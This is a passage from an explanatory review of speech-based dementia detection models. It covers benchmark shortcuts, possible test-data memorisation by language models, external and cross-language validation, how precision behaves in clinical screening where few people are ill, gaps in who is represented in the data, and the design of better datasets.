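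Shortcuts in the Pitt data may also have raised the classifier's scores. It was trained and tested on different speakers, but they all came from Pitt. The researchers removed some of the known cues, but they kept the original, noisy audio and did not match the groups by age. A classifier that can draw on thousands of neurons could use differences in noise or age. The word-count result makes it unlikely that noise explains all of the classifier's performance, but we can't tell from an AUC of 0.97 within Pitt how much of the signal comes from illness.

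### Could the models have seen the test data?

Developers train large models on text from across the internet, which may include parts of a public benchmark. If the training text included a test transcript with its diagnosis, the model may answer correctly because it memorized the label. Even a small overlap would matter. If a model had memorized ten of the 71 ADReSSo test labels and got 75% of the others right, its accuracy would be 79% instead of 75%, a gain as large as many that these papers report.

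DementiaBank requires registration, so the full corpus is less likely to be in pretrained models' training data, but papers print excerpts from it. Heitz and colleagues, for example, quote several patients along with GPT-4's ratings. Taherinezhad and colleagues do not report checking for contamination.

The direct answers suggest that these models are unlikely to have memorised most of the labels, because a model that had should do far better than GPT-4o's F1 of 0.73 or Qwen3-Omni's UAR of 0.75. A few remembered cases would still be hard to notice. Newer models have different training data and need their own check.

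Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a transcript by giving it the first half and seeing whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A model that fails to do so may still have seen the transcript in training, because it can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. A better test would use picture descriptions recorded after the model's training cutoff, with the diagnoses kept private. The same precaution applies to synthetic data, since a language model that had memorised test transcripts could reproduce them in the training data it generates.

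## Do the models work on new patients, in other languages and in clinics?

Models that detect dementia from speech usually score lower on people from another dataset, and some drop to about chance level. How far they drop depends on what else changes besides the speakers. In the largest test in ordinary clinics described here, a model worked almost as well in a second city as in the first, but only three in ten of the people it flagged were impaired.

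### What an external test can change

A new dataset has different speakers, who may be older, less educated or from another region. The microphone and the room usually change too. The task may be a conversation instead of a picture description. The patients may be less ill, speak another language or make up a smaller share of the speakers.

When the share of ill people changes, accuracy, precision and F1 can change even if the model recognises patients and healthy people as well as before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on that share, so they are better for comparing datasets.

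Most external tests change several of these things at once, but *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, separated some of them. Balanced accuracy, another name for UAR, fell by 1.9 points on repeat takes, by 12.5 points under different recording conditions and by 16.3 points on another corpus. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. But most of the loss came with the change in recording conditions, as one would expect if the models had partly learned the sound of the recordings.

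### Dementia models on other datasets

Three studies each trained a model on Pittsburgh recordings and tested it on recordings that other people had collected. Lima and colleagues used 100 measures of word choice from ADReSSo. *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* (Madden, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) combined weighted word counts with text embeddings from the whole Pitt corpus. *Integrating acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer's detection* (Kurdi, 2026) used the sound and sound structure of speech in ADReSS.

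| Model | External test | Main changes | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Lu, 54 people | Speakers, age, equipment | AUC 0.86 | AUC 0.85 |
| Same | 22 retirement-home residents | Speakers, equipment, severity, label, language for eight people | AUC 0.86 | AUC 0.65 |
| Madden and colleagues | Lu, 43 people | Speakers, age, equipment, share of ill people | Accuracy 0.92, recall 0.93 | Accuracy 0.70, recall 0.44 |
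| Kurdi | Delaware | Speakers, equipment, tasks, severity | F1 0.89 | F1 0.64 |

Two of these models were tested on the Lu corpus, where people describe the same picture in the same language as in the Pittsburgh data but are about 79 years old on average, more than ten years older. The model by Lima and colleagues performed almost as well on Lu as on the Pittsburgh data. The model by Madden and colleagues identified only seven of the 16 people with Alzheimer's disease, and its AUC was 0.64.

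The two tests were not identical, as Lima and colleagues counted everyone with dementia as ill, while Madden and colleagues left out 11 people with other diagnoses. The second model also had more than 10,000 inputs and only 337 training recordings, which made it much more likely to overfit. It was trained on the full Pitt corpus, in which the patients are older than the controls, whereas ADReSSo's organisers had tried to match the groups by age. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and so could chance. With so few people tested, the 95% confidence intervals for the two AUCs are about 0.74 to 0.95 and 0.46 to 0.82.

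The drop in accuracy that Madden and colleagues report is also probably too large. Their accuracy of 0.92 comes from 97 Pitt recordings. The same model's accuracy was 0.79 on another 115 Pitt recordings, which they had set aside for development. Its accuracy across both sets was about 0.85, so a fairer estimate of the drop is 15 points instead of 22.

Lowering the threshold would not fix this model. Madden and colleagues calculated that raising its recall on Lu to 0.85 would cut its precision to 0.39. That corresponds to finding 14 of the 16 patients while wrongly flagging 22 of the 27 healthy people. Labelling everyone ill would give almost the same precision, 0.37.

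They also ran the model on the whole Lu corpus, including the other diagnoses, to imitate referrals to a memory clinic. They describe this as a test of dementia against healthy controls and report a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.50. Those scores fit 16 ill people and 38 others almost exactly, as if the people with other kinds of dementia had been counted as controls, but they don't fit 27 ill and 27 healthy people. The result therefore only weakly supports the paper's claim that the model could help to sort such referrals.

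### Milder illness and other tasks

The residents in the study by Lima and colleagues were harder to classify for several reasons besides the change of label. Their average MMSE score was 24.9, so most had mild impairment or none. Eight of the 22 spoke Spanish, and the researchers had GPT-4o translate their transcripts into English before measuring word choice. Translation can replace a vague or odd word with a more ordinary one.

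The model correctly classified about ten of the 14 impaired residents and four of the eight unimpaired ones. That is a specificity of 50%, but with only eight unimpaired people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The paper reports narrower intervals, which reflect only how much the results varied when the model was retrained on resampled data.

A second model, which estimates a person's MMSE score, was off by an average of 3.7 points on ADReSSo and 3.3 points on the residents. Lima and colleagues find this more encouraging, but the residents' scores vary much less than those in ADReSSo. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, guessing the group's average for everyone would be off by about 5.3 points on ADReSSo and only about 3.1 on the residents, so the model was more accurate than guessing only on ADReSSo.

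In Kurdi's test, more than half of the drop in F1 came from the new dataset being harder. The patients in the Delaware corpus have mild cognitive impairment (MCI) instead of Alzheimer's disease, and they describe several pictures, retell Cinderella and explain how to make a sandwich. Even a model trained on Delaware reached an F1 of only 0.74. The harder dataset therefore accounts for about 0.15 of the fall from 0.89, and the other 0.10 came from training on different people and a different task.

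The starting score of 0.89 was probably too high as well, since it appears to be the best result from many combinations of features and classifiers tested on the same 48 people. An F1 of 0.64 is poor, because calling everyone impaired would score 0.67 in a group where half the people have MCI. Zolnour and colleagues reached only 0.73 on the Delaware data, even after retraining on Delaware speakers and adding synthetic transcripts.

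Features that describe rhythm and melody transferred worst, with an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for features based on speech sounds and syllables. Kurdi suggests that rhythm depends heavily on the task and on personal style. For example, people pace a recipe differently from a picture description.

Some reports of successful transfer are not external tests, because the training and test datasets share recordings. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports weighted F1 scores mostly above 70–80% for models trained on one English dataset and tested on another. Its English dementia datasets include Pitt and ADReSS, which have recordings in common.

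### Other languages

*Forgotten Words* (2026) measured the effect of language alone by comparing English transcripts with human translations of them into Filipino. A BERT model trained on the English versions had an F1 of 0.95 on English and 0.46 on Filipino. When trained on the Filipino versions, it scored 0.98 on Filipino and 0.71 on English. The people, the picture and the diagnoses were the same in both versions, so neither equipment nor severity can explain the drop. A simpler classifier based on word counts scored about 0.65 when trained on either language and tested on the other, perhaps because some words stay the same in translation.

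Real cross-language tests also involve new speakers and new recording conditions. *Cross-Lingual Alzheimer's Disease Speech Detection* applied a classifier trained on English speech to the Mandarin dataset NCMMSC2021 and obtained an AUC of 0.51, close to chance. The paper proposes that some features indicate illness in one language and health in the other. For example, if patients varied their pitch less than healthy speakers in English but more in Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words, the classifier would count a sign of illness as a sign of health, cancelling out other features that still work. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with the features carrying no information in Mandarin.

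If features do reverse in a new language, a team needs at least a few diagnosed speakers of that language to find out which ones. For example, one entry to the ADReSS-M competition, *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection From Spontaneous Speech* (2023), trained a model first on English and then on batches that mixed English and Greek. Because the model had trained on Greek, its score doesn't show how well an English-only model would do on Greek speakers. The Greek part of the dataset also has only 46 people, who described a different picture from the English speakers.

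Models trained on both languages can also do poorly on new speakers. TAUKADIAL includes English and Mandarin speakers, some with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), in both its training and test sets. According to *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025), several earlier systems did well in cross-validation but stayed below 60% on the test set. The test speakers did the same tasks and came from the same studies as the training speakers, so the mildness of the impairment and the small samples probably caused much of the difficulty.

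Two Mandarin datasets can also differ enough to affect accuracy. Li and Wu (2026), in *Multidimensional Prosodic and Semantic Coherence Modeling for Mandarin Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*, report 89% accuracy on NCMMSC2021 and 77% after adding recordings from the Chou corpus, a Mandarin collection in DementiaBank. If one model produced both figures, its accuracy on the Chou recordings alone was about 70%. Half of the Chou recordings were in the training data, so a model trained without that corpus might have done worse.

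When diagnoses are unevenly spread across the languages in a dataset, a model can learn to use language as a shortcut. In PREPARE, a multilingual dataset, every Mandarin speaker has MCI. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) reports that both of its models therefore labelled every Mandarin recording as MCI. They would have mislabelled any healthy Mandarin speaker too, but this error could not have been detected with the dataset's own test, which includes no healthy Mandarin speakers.

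### Recordings from routine doctor's visits

The studies so far asked people to perform a task. Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025) instead recorded ordinary visits to the doctor for *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, which appeared in *JAMA Neurology* in June 2026. They developed the model on 787 patients in New York and tested it on 179 in Chicago. All the patients were at least 55, spoke English and had no recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia.

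Each patient wore a small recorder with a clip-on microphone during the visit, which lasted about half an hour in New York. A researcher then gave them the MoCA, and the team defined impairment as a score at least one standard deviation below the norm for the person's age and education. Software cut the recordings into 30-second pieces, and Whisper's internal layers turned each piece into an embedding. A classifier scored each piece, and the team combined the scores into one for each patient. The model used only these embeddings, without a transcript.

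| | New York (787) | Chicago (179) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Sensitivity | 83.4% | 68.2% |
| Specificity | 44.4% | 63.6% |
| Precision | 28.2% | 30.4% |

These figures are for recordings with the background noise removed. With untreated audio, the AUC was 0.733 in New York and 0.724 in Chicago. *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reported "an overall accuracy of around 73%", but that figure is the AUC. The Chicago results correspond to the model finding 23 of about 34 impaired patients and wrongly flagging 53 of the 145 others. Its accuracy was therefore about 64%, while labelling every patient unimpaired would have been 81% accurate.

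The AUC probably held up because the task, the recording protocol, the test for impairment and the share of impaired people were all nearly the same in both cities. Colonel and colleagues also recruited impaired and unimpaired patients from the same waiting rooms, and nobody had a diagnosis that the doctor could react to. This removes most of the shortcuts found in the Pitt corpus, so the score is much more believable than typical benchmark scores, though it is lower.

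The sensitivity and specificity are less certain. Colonel and colleagues chose thresholds to give a precision of around 30%. In Chicago, precision was 30.4% for all three versions of the audio, although sensitivity ranged from 49% to 68%, so the team probably adjusted the thresholds on the Chicago patients. A new clinic would have to use a threshold set elsewhere, and its sensitivity and specificity could differ from those reported.

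Many of the patients who fell below the study's MoCA cut-off may be at the low end of normal. The cut-off was one standard deviation below average, and about 16% of a normally distributed healthy population would score that low. In the study, 21% of patients did. A positive result therefore means that someone would probably do badly on a short test, and doesn't establish that they are ill.

### Screening when few people are ill

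Precision, also called the positive predictive value, is lower in a clinic than on a balanced benchmark such as ADReSS because fewer people are ill. It follows from three numbers:

precision = (sensitivity × share ill) / (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share ill))

The table applies this to 1,000 people and a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| Share of people who are ill | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
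|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 160 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. When one person in ten is ill, there are nine healthy people for every patient, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces many false alarms. Specificity would have to rise to about 98% to bring precision back to 80% at that share with the same sensitivity.

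A negative result is more likely to be right when the disease is rarer. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, a negative result is right 97% of the time, which is a small improvement on the 90% chance of being healthy that a person had before the test.

For the primary-care model, Psychiatric News reports that precision would fall to 16% in a clinic where one patient in ten is impaired.

In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, Heitz, Engler and Langer (2026) show the same effect in real data. They recorded about 1,000 older adults in Britain and the United States describing pictures, and tried to identify those with unusually low scores on language tests. Only eight of the 196 people in the held-out group had such scores. The AUC was fairly good at 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for random ranking.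 Most of the people ranked as likeliest to have low scores would therefore not have them.

In practice, the results can be even worse than the table shows, because it assumes that sensitivity stays at 80%. Sensitivity will probably drop too, since people identified through screening tend to have milder symptoms than patients at a memory clinic.

### False alarms, missed cases and whether to screen

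A false alarm can leave a healthy person worrying about dementia for months while they wait for an appointment. It also takes up specialist time that someone else needs. A missed case can delay treatment, and someone with real symptoms may not mention them to a doctor after a reassuring result.

Colonel and colleagues list reasons to look for impairment early: some causes are reversible, some medications make thinking worse, and families can get support sooner. They also note that doctors who don't use formal tests miss up to 76% of cases. But the US Preventive Services Task Force has found too little evidence to judge whether screening older adults for impairment does more good than harm. A more accurate speech model would not settle that question, because the answer depends on what happens to people after a positive result.

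Researchers often argue, as Madden and colleagues and Li and Wu do, that a missed case is worse than a false alarm. The threshold should reflect how much worse it is. With 80 cases found and 180 false alarms, flagging people does more good than harm only if the benefit of finding one case is more than 2.25 times the harm of one false alarm. That judgement depends on the treatments available and the length of the waiting list, so it can differ between clinics.

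A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a ten-minute test. Colonel and colleagues propose that patients flagged by their model take the MoCA or a similar test. In Chicago, the model would have sent 76 patients for testing, and 23 of them would have done badly. Testing 76 patients at random would have found about 14. Using the recordings would therefore have made testing more efficient, but it would have missed a third of the impaired patients that testing everyone would have found.

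Another option is for the model to give no result in uncertain cases. Lima and colleagues divided people into low, medium and high risk and measured performance only on the low and high groups. Specificity rose from 83% to 97% on ADReSSo. Among the retirement-home residents it rose from 53% to 74%, but sensitivity fell from 70% to 53%. A clinic would also have to include the cost of assessing the medium-risk group.

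### Who is missing from the data

English is by far the most common language in the field, followed by Mandarin. Even in diverse cities, language can keep people out of studies. Colonel and colleagues lost 208 people in New York who couldn't complete the initial interview in English. Bilingual speakers may also search for words in their second language, which a model could mistake for a symptom.

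Ethnic minorities are also often missing. About 91% of the participants in the study by Heitz, Engler and Langer were white. The New York patients were more diverse, with 32% Black and 26% Hispanic. Researchers have also begun to recruit outside memory clinics. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* describes a study at a New York home nursing agency that serves about 50,000 patients a year, more than 30% of them Black.

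People who volunteer for research tend to have more schooling. In the British and American study, 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Vocabulary and sentence length depend on education, so a model may classify plain speech as a sign of decline if the healthy speakers in its training data were mostly graduates. Testing for this means comparing false-alarm rates between people with more and less schooling, and few datasets include enough healthy people with little education to do this.

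Of the 2,894 New York patients whom the researchers reached by telephone, 60% refused to take part. People who are worried about their memory, or who don't notice that it is failing, may be more likely to refuse.

Perhaps the most serious gap for clinical use is that many datasets exclude people with other illnesses that change speech, such as stroke, depression, hearing loss and Parkinson's disease. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* applied Parkinson's models in a dementia setting and found that they mostly separated patients in general from healthy people. A dementia model trained only on people with dementia and healthy volunteers could have the same flaw. It might mistake depression for dementia, and a test that included no depressed people would not reveal the error.

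### Does the same person get the same result twice?

A person's speech varies with sleep, mood and medication. If this variation changes the model's result, a single recording is a poor basis for a referral. Researchers measure how stable the results are by recording people twice within a short time, before the illness can progress.

Kurdi cites a speech measure taken from clinical interviews with an intraclass correlation of about 0.62 between repeat recordings. Roughly speaking, 62% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people, and 38% reflected the occasion. The size of the random variation follows from this:

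typical error of one score = √(1 − 0.62) × standard deviation of scores ≈ 0.62 standard deviations

Two recordings of an unchanged person can then easily differ by a standard deviation. To be 95% confident that someone has declined, a doctor would need to see a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, which is more than most patients change in a year or so. If errors on different days are independent, as is usually assumed, averaging two recordings per assessment would raise the correlation to about 0.77, and averaging four would raise it to about 0.87.

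The small loss of accuracy on repeat takes in the Parkinson's study is more reassuring, but it was measured across the whole group. Group accuracy can stay the same while individual diagnoses change, if as many switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Studies should therefore also report how many people got the same diagnosis both times. The Pitt corpus can't be used for this, because its repeat recordings are about a year apart and a patient's speech may have changed.

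### What better collections do differently

PROCESS-2, a British dataset of 400 people, avoids several of the Pitt corpus's problems. Pahar and colleagues recruited patients in a dozen parts of the country, including London, Sheffield and Southampton. Everyone heard the same virtual agent and used the same website, often at home. The three groups have similar average ages, between 71 and 74. The team also included people with a past stroke or a psychiatric illness, as long as they could consent.

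The dataset still has biases. Men make up 70% of the dementia group but only 47% of the controls, so guessing "dementia" for every man and "healthy" for every woman would give an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.62. Patients came largely through memory services and controls through volunteer registries, so motivation, education and equipment may differ between the groups. Everyone spoke British English and completed only one session. The study also excluded people who could not consent, including many with advanced dementia.

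Pahar and colleagues checked for differences in recording quality by comparing the power of the speech with the power of the pauses, and found no significant difference between the groups. But the published ratio averages about −18 dB, which would mean the pauses were about 60 times as powerful as the speech. That can't be right for recordings that people could transcribe, so the check is not much use. Training a model on the silence alone would be a better check.

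In the benchmark, performance on remote recordings also depended on good transcription. When DistilBERT used picture descriptions to tell ill people from healthy ones, its macro-F1 was 0.85 with typed transcripts, but 0.64 with Whisper's and 0.72 with wav2vec 2.0's. The word error rates of the two recognisers were about 40% and 60%, respectively, partly because the typed transcripts include speaker labels and hesitations. Some of the gap in macro-F1 may arise because the typing style of the human transcripts is itself linked to the diagnosis, a clue that automatic transcripts don't contain.

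The largest remaining weakness is the test set. Pahar and colleagues held back 20% of the participants for testing, but they had recruited them together with the rest. The dataset's participant table gives age, gender, diagnosis and MMSE score but not the clinic or the device. Other researchers therefore can't train a model on eleven of the twelve areas and test it on the other, which would show whether it works in a clinic that contributed no training data.

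For such a test to work, each site has to recruit both patients and controls. Otherwise a model can use differences between sites to predict the diagnosis, and nobody can calculate specificity at a site that supplied only patients. The simplest way to get both groups is to invite everyone who attends and diagnose them all afterwards in the same way, as Colonel and colleagues did.

This approach needs many more people. Measuring a specificity of about 90% to within three points takes roughly 380 healthy participants. If one person in ten is ill, a study has to recruit 1,000 people to include 100 patients, and 100 patients are only enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight points. Recording a few hundred of the participants again a week or two later would show how stable the results are. The team should keep at least one site out of all development work and should not see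 its diagnoses until the model and its threshold are fixed.
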